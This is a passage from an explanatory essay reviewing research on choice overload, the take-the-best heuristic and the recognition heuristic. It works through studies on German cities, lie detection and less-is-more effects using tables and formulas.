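
Choice overload is a separate claim about having too many options. Researchers usually measure whether people choose anything and how satisfied they are afterwards, so there may be no criterion for judging the choice itself. Adding an option also changes the task, while adding a cue gives people more information about the same question.

In the most famous experiment, published by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, shoppers at an upscale grocery store passed a table of exotic jams. When the table displayed six jams, 30% of those who saw them bought one, compared with 3% when it displayed 24. Scheibehenne (2008), in *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, could not reproduce the effect in three studies with 850 people, including one on jam.

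*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so on average larger selections made almost no difference. But results varied a great deal between studies. People with expertise or clear preferences tended to benefit from more options, and published studies found more overload than unpublished ones. There was little sign of an inverted U, since a curve fitted to the number of options explained only 2% of the variation in effects. A second meta-analysis (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that choice overload does occur under certain conditions, for example when the options are complex or people are unsure what they want.

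Some of these conditions suggest that information is part of the problem. In *Less may be more when choosing is difficult* (Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber, 2010), people chose from either 6 or 30 products. The larger selection of pens lowered satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations when each pen came with six attributes, but raised it by 0.12 when each came with one. For MP3 players, the larger selection lowered satisfaction by 0.54 with nine attributes and raised it by 0.28 with four. Time pressure may matter too. According to figures collected by Scheibehenne and colleagues, Inbar and colleagues found a drop of 1.21 standard deviations when people chose chocolates under time pressure and only 0.08 when they did not, though each comparison had just 21 participants.

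Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024) do defend an inverted U for choice in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*. In their model, satisfaction peaks at a moderate number of options. But they assume that there is an optimal number, and that beyond it people have no preferences among the options they failed to examine. The downturn follows from these assumptions, so only their experiment, in which 240 students rated between 4 and 24 mugs, can provide evidence for it. They report that the results closely match the model. However, they measured satisfaction by whether students agreed that they would buy the mug they had ranked first, which could easily reflect confidence instead.

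### Distraction and feeling overwhelmed

Irrelevant information can also worsen a judgement without exceeding anyone's capacity. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes research by Samantha Kleinberg's team on how people use diagrams of cause and effect. A diagram might show that salty food raises blood pressure, but also that drinking water reduces thirst, which doesn't help someone worried about blood pressure. Extra details like this made people's decisions worse, but the decisions quickly improved when the researchers highlighted the important part.

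The highlighting left all the information in place, so quantity can't have been the whole problem. Kleinberg argues that people struggle to work out which parts deserve attention. People face the same difficulty when they look for the strong cues in a shuffled file, and under time pressure distraction and overload may be hard to separate. They are easier to separate when every item matters, because highlighting can't then show people what to ignore. If someone still can't combine the items, distraction doesn't explain why.

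Many writers define overload by how it feels. *Protect our environment from information overload* (2024), a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, cites a definition of overload as a "negative psychological state" in which people feel that they are receiving too much information and that this hinders their work, but adds that no definition is universally accepted. If overload is a feeling, a questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure it. Meyer (not Johnson's co-author) used one in *Information overload in marketing management* (1998) and found that managers with more information available felt more overloaded.

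Feeling overloaded matters to managers' working lives, but it is no guide to how well they judge. *Decision Quality and Information Load* (1987) reports an experiment in which more information made people's decisions worse and made them more confident. Jacoby's participants felt better as their scores fell. People can have so much information that their accuracy falls without their noticing. They can also feel swamped by a file and still judge well from its first page.

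### When overload explains a result

The inverted U makes it easy to argue in a circle. A researcher can say that people had passed the peak if they judge worse with more information, and that they had not yet reached it if they don't. No result could count against the theory unless researchers can locate the peak without looking at how well people judged.

Before looking for a cause, an experimenter needs to establish that people do worse with the added cues than without them, on the same question and with the same chance of guessing correctly. She should also check that a competent user of those cues would not have done worse, as Handzic did by fitting regressions to the ice-cream data.

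She can then vary people's capacity while keeping the information the same. If overload caused the decline, a notepad or a longer session should help people more when they have many cues than when they have few, and a deadline or a distracting memory task should also hurt them more with many cues. Suppose people are 80% accurate with three cues and 70% accurate with ten. If notes raise accuracy with ten cues to 79% and don't change accuracy with three, limited memory is a good explanation for the decline. If notes add five points to both, they are useful in general, but the gap between three cues and ten still needs explaining.

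It also helps to know which cues people relied on. Overload should make them neglect good cues they would otherwise have used, or use them erratically, as Slovic's handicappers seem to have done. If they read everything but trust one new cue too much, as the basketball fans did with team names, extra time or help with remembering may not help. Handzic did not vary her students' time or give some of them help with remembering. Chervany and Dickson, and Quan and Chin, made the information easier to combine but did not test whether this helped more with many cues than with few.

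## Take-the-best and judging nearly as well with less information

Step (2) of the overload argument is that people with a few cues judge by simple heuristics, and that these heuristics are near-optimal. Researchers can test the second part on a computer, without participants, and most of the evidence for step (2) comes from such tests.

### Simon's scissors

Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the mind's computing power and the other is the structure of the task. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argued that many psychologists overlooked the task and took his idea of bounded rationality to mean only that people's minds are limited. A limited mind can do well if its methods suit the tasks it meets. One such method is satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. Someone who looks for a flat in this way takes the first one with a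 low enough rent and a short enough commute, and then stops looking.

The term has since spread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality. Gigerenzer and Goldstein thought the original idea was too vague and wanted rules exact enough to run on a computer. In their main proposal, take-the-best, a person stops at the first cue that settles the question, much as a person who satisfices stops at the first option that is good enough.

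### How take-the-best works

Suppose someone has to say from memory which of two German cities has more inhabitants. She has a rough ranking of the cues by validity. A cue's validity is how often it correctly identifies the larger city when one city has the feature and the other doesn't. For example, when only one of two cities has a football team in the top league, that city is larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of 0.87.

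If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses that one, by the recognition heuristic. If she has heard of both, she follows three rules:

1. **Search order.** She starts with the most valid cue and recalls whether each city has the feature.
2. **Stopping rule.** If she knows that one city has it, and does not know the same of the other, she stops. Otherwise she moves on to the next cue.
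3. **Decision rule.** She chooses the city that has the feature. If no cue separates the cities, she guesses.

The table applies this to Hamburg and Cologne, using the nine cues that Gigerenzer and Goldstein collected.

| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs it separates | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | Yes | Yes |
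| Top-league football team | 0.87 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | 34% | No | Yes |
| University | 0.71 | 51% | Yes | Yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | No | No |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | No | No |

The first four cues don't separate the cities. The fifth does, so she stops there and chooses Hamburg. Hamburg is the correct answer, with about 1.65 million inhabitants in these data against about 950,000 in Cologne. She never reaches the licence plate cue, which favours Cologne. Someone who counted all nine cues would have found five features for each city and had to guess.

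The same procedure gives the wrong answer for Essen and Dortmund. Both were exposition sites, but only Dortmund had a top-league team, so she chooses Dortmund, although Essen was slightly larger.

### The German cities competition

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities, and who knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about the ones they recognised. They compared take-the-best with five methods that colleagues in statistics and economics had suggested, all of which use every cue.

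Tallying counts the features each city has, and weighted tallying multiplies each feature by its validity before adding. Two linear models also subtract points for features that a city lacks. Multiple regression weights the cues to allow for overlap between them, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein fitted those weights to the true populations. They also tried two rules that stop at the first cue that separates the two cities but don't search in order of validity. The "minimalist" rule takes cues in random order, and "take-the-last" starts with the cue that settled the previous question.

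| Method | Average accuracy | Cue values looked up, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 5.9 |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8% | 20 |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 20 |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 20 |
| Minimalist | 64.7% | 5.6 |
| Take-the-last | 64.5% | 5.3 |
| Weighted linear model | 62.3% | 20 |
| Unit-weight linear model | 62.1% | 20 |

Take-the-best matched the accuracy of its best rival with less than a third of the information. The percentages look low because many of the simulated people knew very little. Among those who knew every fact about the cities they recognised, regression was slightly more accurate, at 69.4% compared with take-the-best's 69.1%.

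The two linear models did worse because most cities lack most of the features, so a familiar city could lose more points than one the person had never heard of. This had little to do with how the models weighted the cues. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition rule to these models, the difference disappeared.

The remaining methods performed so similarly that we learn more from the competition about the task than about take-the-best. Counting features did almost as well, and so did looking at cues in random order. The competition also did not establish how well the best possible method would do. Gigerenzer and Goldstein acknowledged that they could not claim to have picked the best rivals, and while correcting the proofs they learned that a regression on the cities' ranks did slightly better than one on their populations.

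The simulated people also had the correct ranking of the cues from the start. A real person has to learn it.

### Predicting new cases

A stricter test is cross-validation, which means learning from some cases and predicting others. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein did this in 1999 with 20 data sets, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Their comparisons are part of the evidence for Gigerenzer and Brighton's less-is-more effect. Take-the-best was one of the simple rules that beat regression on new cases, and it used 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying. Experienced decision theorists had consistently predicted that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

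In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best did about as well as they did when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but worse when they had learned from more. Brighton objected in 2006 that the test had included the cities used for learning, which favours a method that memorises them. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

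Take-the-best does not always beat regression. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices. Take-the-best did better when both methods were trained on 20 cases, but regression did better when they were trained on 100.

### Cues that cannot be outvoted

A person loses nothing by stopping early if the later cues could not have changed her answer. Suppose a linear model gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. An option favoured only by the first cue scores 8, and one favoured by the other three scores 7. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so adding up all the cues gives the same answer as take-the-best. Such weights are called non-compensatory. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last three cues add up to 6, which is more than the first, so someone who stops at the first cue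 will sometimes choose the option with the lower score.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also give a version of this condition for probabilities, which Katsikopoulos and Martignon published in 2006. If the cues' errors are independent, a cue with validity *v* multiplies the odds in favour of an option by *v*/(1 − *v*). Take-the-best is then optimal if each cue's odds are greater than the combined odds of all the cues below it:

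$$\frac{v_i}{1-v_i} > \prod_{k>i}\frac{v_k}{1-v_k}$$

Cues with validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 meet the condition because the first gives odds of 9 to 1, while the other two together give only 3.5 to 1. Cues with validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 do not meet it, because the first gives odds of 4 to 1 and the other two together give 7 to 1.

The same arithmetic explains why the neighbour's opinion didn't improve accuracy in the weather example. The forecast gives odds of 2.33 to 1. The neighbour's opinion and the fact that 60% of afternoons are dry each give odds of 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 2.25 to 1, slightly too low to outweigh the forecast. Where the condition holds, step (3) of the overload argument is true of the weaker cues, because once someone has found a cue that separates the options, the cues below it don't improve accuracy.

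The German cities don't meet the condition. Having been an exposition site gives a city odds of about 10 to 1 of being the larger, but a football team and an Intercity station would together give the other city odds of about 24 to 1 if the cues were independent. Take-the-best probably still works well because these features tend to occur together in large cities, so strong cues seldom favour different cities.

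### Bias and variance

Non-compensatory weights can explain why take-the-best ties with a method that uses everything, but not why it sometimes wins. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the wins by dividing a method's average error into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average answer across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

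Suppose two people have to estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One always says 95. She has a bias of 5 and no variance, so her squared error is 25. The other uses the average of a small sample. He is right on average, but his estimates have a standard deviation of 8, so his average squared error is 64. She does better by ignoring the data. With a sample four times as large, his standard deviation halves to 4 and his average squared error drops to 16, so he does better.

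Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve predicted new observations best, because the more flexible ones also fitted chance variation in the sample.

Someone who uses take-the-best has to learn only the order of the cues and ignores how they overlap, which is hard to estimate from a few cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that accounts for overlap when it ranks the cues. The greedy version fit known cases better but was less accurate at predicting the populations of new cities. In an artificial environment with highly valid cues, it was also less accurate than take-the-best, because it had more variance.

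In a second artificial environment, the greedy version outperformed take-the-best. The cues there were uncorrelated and non-compensatory, which should suit take-the-best, and it did have no bias. It performed worse because its variance was higher. A rule can therefore be ideal for someone who knows the cues' true ranking but the wrong choice for someone who has to learn it from a small sample.

In *Why Heuristics Work*, Gigerenzer describes how 12 sophisticated methods of dividing money among investments compared with the simple rule of giving each an equal share. The sophisticated methods learned from ten years of data, but none of them beat the equal split. With 50 investments, they would have needed about 500 years of data to do so.

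Variance may also have hurt Handzic's students when they had to learn about three cues instead of one. It would not explain a decline among people who already knew how useful each cue was.

### Discounting information instead of discarding it

The two people in the example could combine their estimates instead of ignoring the small, unreliable sample. When the sample is small, the best mixture gives it a weight of 28% and the fixed guess 72%. With four times the data, the sample's weight rises to 61%.

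| Method | Error with a small sample | Error with four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 95 | 25 | 25 |
| Use only the sample | 64 | 16 |
| Best mixture | 18 | 10 |

The mixture wins in both columns. Parpart and colleagues make the same point about heuristics. They begin with ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights *w* that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w \rVert^2$$

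The first term is the model's error on the cases it learned from, where *y* holds the outcomes and *X* the cues. The second term penalizes large weights. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ is equivalent to starting with a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

Parpart and colleagues also assume that the person knows which way each cue points. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero but also become equal. Only their relative sizes matter for choosing between two options, so the result is tallying. In a second model, the prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, and an infinitely strong prior produces take-the-best. Each heuristic is therefore at one end of a range of models, with ordinary regression at the other.

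They then tested these models on the same 20 data sets. In all 20, the most accurate model lay between the two ends. They conclude that the heuristics do well because a strong prior happens to suit many environments. They also conclude that using all the information with a suitable prior is better still, which fits Good's theorem.

Defenders of heuristics can reply that the better models may be too hard for people to use. Parpart and colleagues accept that the brain may have no practical way of computing them, in which case heuristics would be efficient substitutes. Gigerenzer had already argued that finding the best solution to many real problems is beyond any mind or machine. Working out the best mixture's weights of 28% and 61% also requires knowing how far the fixed guess is from the truth.

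A later paper, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), derives take-the-best as the best procedure for a reasoner who is unsure how reliable her cues are, but only if the cues' validities meet a certain condition. Another, *Robust priors for regularized regression*, uses heuristics as a starting point for learning. It pulls the regression weights towards the heuristic's answer, whereas ridge regression pulls them towards zero.

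The overload argument only requires heuristics to be near-optimal, so Parpart and colleagues' result is a problem for it only where the intermediate models are much more accurate than the heuristics.

### Do people use take-the-best?

In 1996 Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed "for the moment" that people use take-the-best, and asked only how accurate it would be. Arndt Bröder tested the assumption in four experiments with 210 participants, published in 2000. The first ruled out the idea that everyone uses the rule for every judgement of this kind. He classified up to 28% of the participants as users of the rule in the second experiment and 53% in the third. In the fourth, having to pay for information made people more likely to use it.

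Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks reported similar results in 2003. In their two experiments, most participants looked up only part of the information, but just a third followed all three rules of take-the-best. Many kept collecting information after finding a cue that separated the options. These results support the first half of step (2) for some people in some conditions. They are less useful for explaining overload, because information is free in most overload experiments, and people who stop early to save money may read everything when they don't have to pay.

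Gigerenzer cites a 2003 study by Bröder as evidence that people don't use heuristics only because they lack the capacity for anything better. If they did, more capable people should use them less. In the study, cognitive ability seemed to be linked more to choosing a heuristic that suits the task than to carrying one out well. However, *Heuristics from bounded meta learned inference* (2022) describes mixed evidence on whether people apply heuristics.

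A recent set of experiments supports a more flexible account. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes theories as computer programs, designs experiments to distinguish between them and runs the experiments on people recruited online. In one run, 250 people chose between products after seeing ratings by several experts whose validities they knew. The theory that best predicted their choices was that people weight each expert's rating by that expert's validity raised to some power.

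This theory includes the older ones as special cases. A power of 0 gives every cue the same weight, which is tallying. A power of 1 uses the validities themselves as weights. With a power of 10, cues with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have weights of about 0.35, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01. Each weight is greater than the sum of those after it, so the answers are the same as take-the-best's.

Jagadish and colleagues also tested the theory on choices from an older study that used those four validities. The average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing each option was 0.038 for flexible weighting, 0.054 for weighting by validity, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. People may have been right to use all four ratings. If the experts' errors were independent, the best expert's rating gives odds of 9 to 1 and the other three together give 14 to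 1, so those three should overrule the best expert when they all disagree with him.

These comparisons pool many people's choices, and a mixture of people who tally and people who use take-the-best could look like flexible weighting. Gigerenzer and Brighton call for individual-level tests for this kind of reason in *Towards competitive instead of biased testing of heuristics*, their reply to two critics. But Jagadish and colleagues tried a theory in which people switch between take-the-best and weighing all the cues, and it predicted choices less well. A better defence of take-the-best is that the participants had the ratings in front of them, whereas Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed it for judgements from memory, where finding each cue takes some effort.

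### Catching liars with one cue

People who already take the best cue should gain nothing from being told to do so. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave people this instruction in nine studies of lie detection. People are usually only about four percentage points better than chance at detecting lies, and most supposed signs of lying hardly differ between liars and truth-tellers. Detail is one of the few useful cues, because people tend to give more of it when they describe something they really did.

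In the first three studies, participants read students' accounts of what they had just been doing on campus. Half the accounts were lies by students who had carried out a mock theft of an exam. Some participants judged whether each account was true, using any cues they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, or how easily someone could verify it, without being told the study was about lying. In the second and third studies, Verschuere and colleagues averaged the ratings of each account and used a cut-off from one study to classify the accounts in the other. The unguided judgements were right 50% to 52% of the time, and the single-cue ratings 65% to 70%. Averaging reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a typical participant would probably have done worse.

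The method also worked in live interviews. Four interviewers rated how detailed each person's story was from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They believed 91% of the 23 truth-tellers and caught 67% of the 21 liars, which gives a sensitivity (*d'*) of about 1.8.

The choice of cue matters a lot in detecting lies. When participants rated how much speakers looked away, a popular but poor sign of lying, their ratings differed by only 0.21 standard deviations between lies and truths, compared with 1.73 when they rated detail. The choice mattered much less in the German cities task, where picking cues at random lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. Almost all the city cues were fairly good, whereas most cues to lying are close to useless.

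The last two studies are the most relevant to overload. Before deciding whether the person was lying, all the participants rated detail, and some also rated emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory. In the first study, with 146 participants, accuracy was 58.9% with one cue and 54.3% with four. In the second, with 405 participants, it was 66.4% with one and 59.1% with four. The extra cues made people less accurate even though they had all attended to the best one, detail.

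Step (4) predicts this, though four ratings are not much to keep in mind. Verschuere and colleagues point out that there is no clear guidance on how to combine these cues. People may therefore have given the weaker cues too much weight, and more time would not necessarily have helped them.

Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, found a smaller benefit for individual judges. In their first study, with 109 participants, people who followed the detail rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those who judged freely. More than half of the people who judged freely said they had used detail as a cue, and two thirds of those who judged videos freely mentioned nonverbal cues. If their reports are accurate, those who used detail already knew about the best cue but lost its benefit by mixing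 it with others.

In the second study, the benefit of the rule depended on the videos. In one set, liars and truth-tellers looked away equally often, and the rule raised accuracy from 57.1% to 83.5%. In the other, the truth-tellers looked away and the liars did not, and the rule made almost no difference to accuracy (59.5%, against 56.8% for free judgement). Lob and colleagues attribute this to the misleading eye contact.

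Their own description of the videos suggests another explanation. In the set with equal eye contact, the original interviewers had rated the true stories 7.0 for detail on average and the lies 3.0. In the misleading set, the averages were 6.5 and 4.5. Detail was a weaker cue in that set, so the rule would have been less accurate even if nobody had noticed the speakers' eyes. The third study used much the same videos, so the same objection applies to its finding that misleading eye contact weakened the rule.

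Everyone who lied in these studies did so on instruction and had little at stake. A liar who knew the rule could invent more details. The researchers also chose the cue, so the studies show that one good cue can be enough, but not that people can find it by themselves.

### Whose judgements are near-optimal?

The computer tests show that take-the-best can be about as accurate as regression and several other methods. It does best when the cues are non-compensatory or overlap a good deal, or when there are few cases to learn from. These results apply to people only if they use the rule and have the cues in roughly the right order. Experiments by Bröder and by Newell and Shanks suggest that many people don't use it, and in the lie-detection studies, people judged close to chance when a better cue was available.

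This matters for step (3), which says that extra information adds little because people already judge nearly as well as possible. Someone who detects lies 52.6% of the time, when a one-cue rule would get her to 60.9%, has plenty of room to improve. If more information doesn't help her, either she must be using it badly or the information must be poor. The lie-detection studies therefore support step (4) and count against step (2), since people improved when they had fewer cues to combine.

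Before adding any information, an experimenter can check whether people's judgements are near-optimal by comparing them with those of the best available method on the same few cues. Handzic's students were far from optimal by that test, even with a single cue.

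## The recognition heuristic and when knowing less gives better answers

Take-the-best begins with the recognition heuristic, in which someone who has heard of only one of two cities chooses that one. This rule can make a person who has heard of only some of the cities more accurate than one who has heard of them all.

In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out when knowing less should lead to better answers. They had asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had not heard of San Antonio. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011) describes a similar result from a BBC radio programme that asked listeners about Detroit and Milwaukee. In London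 82% correctly chose Detroit, compared with 65% in New York.

The rule is useful only if it works across many pairs of cities. A single pair proves little, because it may happen to favor the foreigners. San Jose is a large city that gets little newspaper coverage, so a question about it could have misled the same Germans.

### Why a familiar name is a useful cue

Newspapers write more about large cities, and people learn the names they read. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of the 83 German cities. The counts correlated 0.70 with the cities' populations and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised them. Recognition correlated 0.60 with population.

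Recognition validity, α, is how often the recognised object has the higher value when a person recognises only one of two objects. For Chicago students judging German cities, it was about 0.8. Among 20 residents of Berlin, it averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities but only 0.64 for the ten largest seas.

People seem to notice when recognition is no use. Recognising a Swiss city is a good guide to its population but almost no guide to its distance from the centre of Switzerland. In a 2006 study by the psychologist Rüdiger Pohl, people chose the recognised city 89% of the time when judging population and 54% of the time when judging distance.

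### Adding up the pairs

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three Parisian sisters who must take a test on the 100 largest German cities. Each question names two of the cities, chosen at random, and asks which is larger. The youngest sister has heard of none of them, the middle sister has heard of 50, and the eldest has studied hard and has heard of all 100.

When a sister recognises one city in a pair, she chooses it and is right with probability α = 0.8. When she recognises neither, she guesses and is right half the time. When she recognises both, she uses whatever else she knows and is right with probability β = 0.6. If she recognises *n* of *N* cities, her expected accuracy is each of these probabilities multiplied by the share of pairs it applies to:

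$$f(n) = \frac{2n(N-n)}{N(N-1)}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{(N-n)(N-n-1)}{N(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \;+\; \frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}\,\beta$$

With 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs.

| Cities recognised | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with neither | Pairs with both | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 3,160 | 190 | 60.1% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
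| 60 | 2,400 | 780 | 1,770 | 68.1% |
| 80 | 1,600 | 190 | 3,160 | 66.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 60.0% |

The middle sister beats the eldest by almost eight percentage points. Someone who recognised only 20 cities would do as well as the eldest.

Suppose a girl who recognises 60 cities learns a 61st. When the new city is paired with one of the 39 she still doesn't know, she no longer has to guess, and her accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. But when it is paired with one of the 60 she already knew, she now recognises both cities and can't use recognition to choose, so her accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. On average, she gains 11.7 correct answers from the first set of pairs and loses 12 from the second.

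When only one city is still unfamiliar, learning it moves all 99 of its pairs from accuracy α to accuracy β. Recognising every city is therefore worse than recognising all but one whenever α is greater than β. If β is at least as high as α, learning another name never lowers accuracy, so the less-is-more effect occurs only when α is greater than β.

This proof assumes that α and β stay the same however many cities a person recognises. That is a strong assumption for the eldest sister, because it means that her studying has made her no better than the middle sister at comparing two cities she recognises. If study had raised her β to 0.7, she would score 70% and come first. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, points out that the example cannot show how α and β change with knowledge, because only the middle sister has a recognition validity.

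Goldstein and Gigerenzer dropped the assumption in a computer simulation. Their program learned the names of the 83 German cities in order of how many Chicago students knew them, and used take-the-best when it recognised both cities. When it also learned two cues about each city, it did worse with all 83 cities than with 23. With all nine cues, the effect nearly disappeared. Pohl cites later simulations by Thorsten Pachur in which changes in α and β could strongly limit the effect.

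### Experiments with people

In Goldstein and Gigerenzer's first experiment, 22 Chicago students compared German cities. When they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average.

A second experiment gave 21 students a reason not to choose the city they recognised. They learned that nine of the 30 largest German cities had a top-league football team, and that cities with a team were larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. They also learned that four well-known cities had a team and four other well-known cities did not. The crucial pairs matched a recognised city without a team against a city the student had never heard of. The students chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases, or 92%, and 12 of the 21 did so every time.

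Goldstein and Gigerenzer took this as support for the idea that recognition alone decides the choice and other cues can't overrule it. But the football evidence was weak. As far as the students knew, five of the 22 remaining cities had a team, so an unfamiliar city had a 5 in 22 chance of having one. On that evidence alone, the unfamiliar city would be larger about 56% of the time, or odds of 1.3 to 1. Recognition, with a validity of about 0.8, gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the recognised city. A student who weighed both cues would still have chosen the recognised city, so the result shows that the students valued recognition but not that they ignored football.

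The evidence for the less-is-more effect itself is weaker. Fifty-two Chicago students scored 71.4% on German cities and 71.1% on American ones. The similarity is surprising because the students knew far more about American cities, but Pohl notes that Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported no statistical test of the difference.

In the last experiment, 16 residents of Munich answered questions about American cities in four weekly sessions. By the fourth week they had seen the unfamiliar names several times and had begun to choose those cities more often over ones they had known all along. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, a drop that was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .04). The result still fits the theory well, because the experimenters had made the names familiar without teaching the residents anything about the cities.

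### Imperfect memory and small effects

The sisters never forget a name or imagine that they have heard one before. Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, allowed for both mistakes. In his model, a person recognises a city she has come across with probability *h*, and wrongly thinks she recognises one she has not come across with probability *f*. *A* is how often a city she has come across is larger than one she has not, and *B* is the accuracy of her knowledge when she has come across both cities and remembers them. The accuracies she achieves in practice are

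$$\alpha_e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (h - f + hfz)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \beta_e = \tfrac{1}{2} + h^2\left(B - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *z* is the chance that she knows something in favour of a city she has come across.

With *A* and *B* both at 0.8, a person with perfect memory would show no less-is-more effect. But Katsikopoulos took *h* = 0.64 and *f* = 0.02 from an experiment on memory for names, and set *z* at 0.5. With these values, α<sub>e</sub> is 0.69 and β<sub>e</sub> is 0.62, and someone who has come across 70 of the 100 cities is right 64% of the time, compared with 62% for someone who has come across all of them. A person who has come across every city can use knowledge only when she remembers both names, which happens 41% of the time, while using recognition mostly requires remembering one.

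Forgetting causes the effect here, and the model does not assume overload. Under overload, *h* would fall as the number of names grew, but in the model it is the same for a person who has come across 70 cities as for one who has come across 100.

Katsikopoulos also calculated how large the effect should be. He tried 800,000 combinations of the model's five quantities, treating them all as equally likely. Where less knowledge gave better answers, the average advantage was one percentage point, or two with perfect memory. Only about 5% of the effects were larger than five points. The sisters' example suggests that the effect is small because people with different amounts of knowledge would mostly get similar scores. Anyone who recognises between 40 and 80 cities scores within about two points of the maximum.

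Such small differences are hard to find in experiments. In another of Pohl's 2006 experiments, students recognised an average of 11 German, 9.5 Italian and 6.6 Belgian cities out of 11 for each country. Their accuracy was 78%, 76% and 75% respectively, so they did slightly better where they recognised more cities. Katsikopoulos replies that the formula predicts this for the German and Italian cities, given how accurate the students' recognition and knowledge were. He and Torsten Reimer had earlier compared seven pairs of three-person groups, and in five pairs the group that recognised fewer cities was more accurate. Pohl objects that they reported no significance tests and that some pairs will show this pattern by chance.

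### Do people ignore what else they know?

People who choose a recognised city may have reasons other than recognition. Someone who has heard of Dallas may also know that it has a large airport. Pohl argues that because people tend to know more about large cities, their other knowledge usually agrees with recognition, so a high rate of choosing the recognised city is weak evidence of how they chose it.

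If people relied on recognition alone, they should choose the recognised city equally often whether it is right or wrong. In a 2008 experiment by Hilbig and Pohl, participants chose it in 82% of the pairs where it was right and 76% of those where it was wrong. This small gap suggests that some people used knowledge beyond recognition at least some of the time.

Averages can also hide differences between people. In 2006 Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth taught German participants whether certain American cities had an international airport. Participants chose the recognised city over an unfamiliar one 98% of the time when they knew it had an airport, 95% when they didn't know, and 82% when they knew it had none. Richter and Späth concluded that people weigh recognition against other cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein obtained the individual results and found that most participants chose the recognised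 city at least 97% of the time even when they knew it had no airport. The rest, who seemed to guess or use some other strategy, lowered the average.

Both sides now accept that people don't follow recognition blindly. Most people have heard of Chernobyl because of its nuclear accident, not its size. Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore add a stage at which people judge whether recognition suits the question. Pohl replies that this stage requires people to search their memory for reasons not to use recognition, so the rule is no longer a shortcut that ends the search. Hilbig, Michalkiewicz and colleagues (2014), in *Whatever the cost*, propose that people combine more information when it takes less effort to get.

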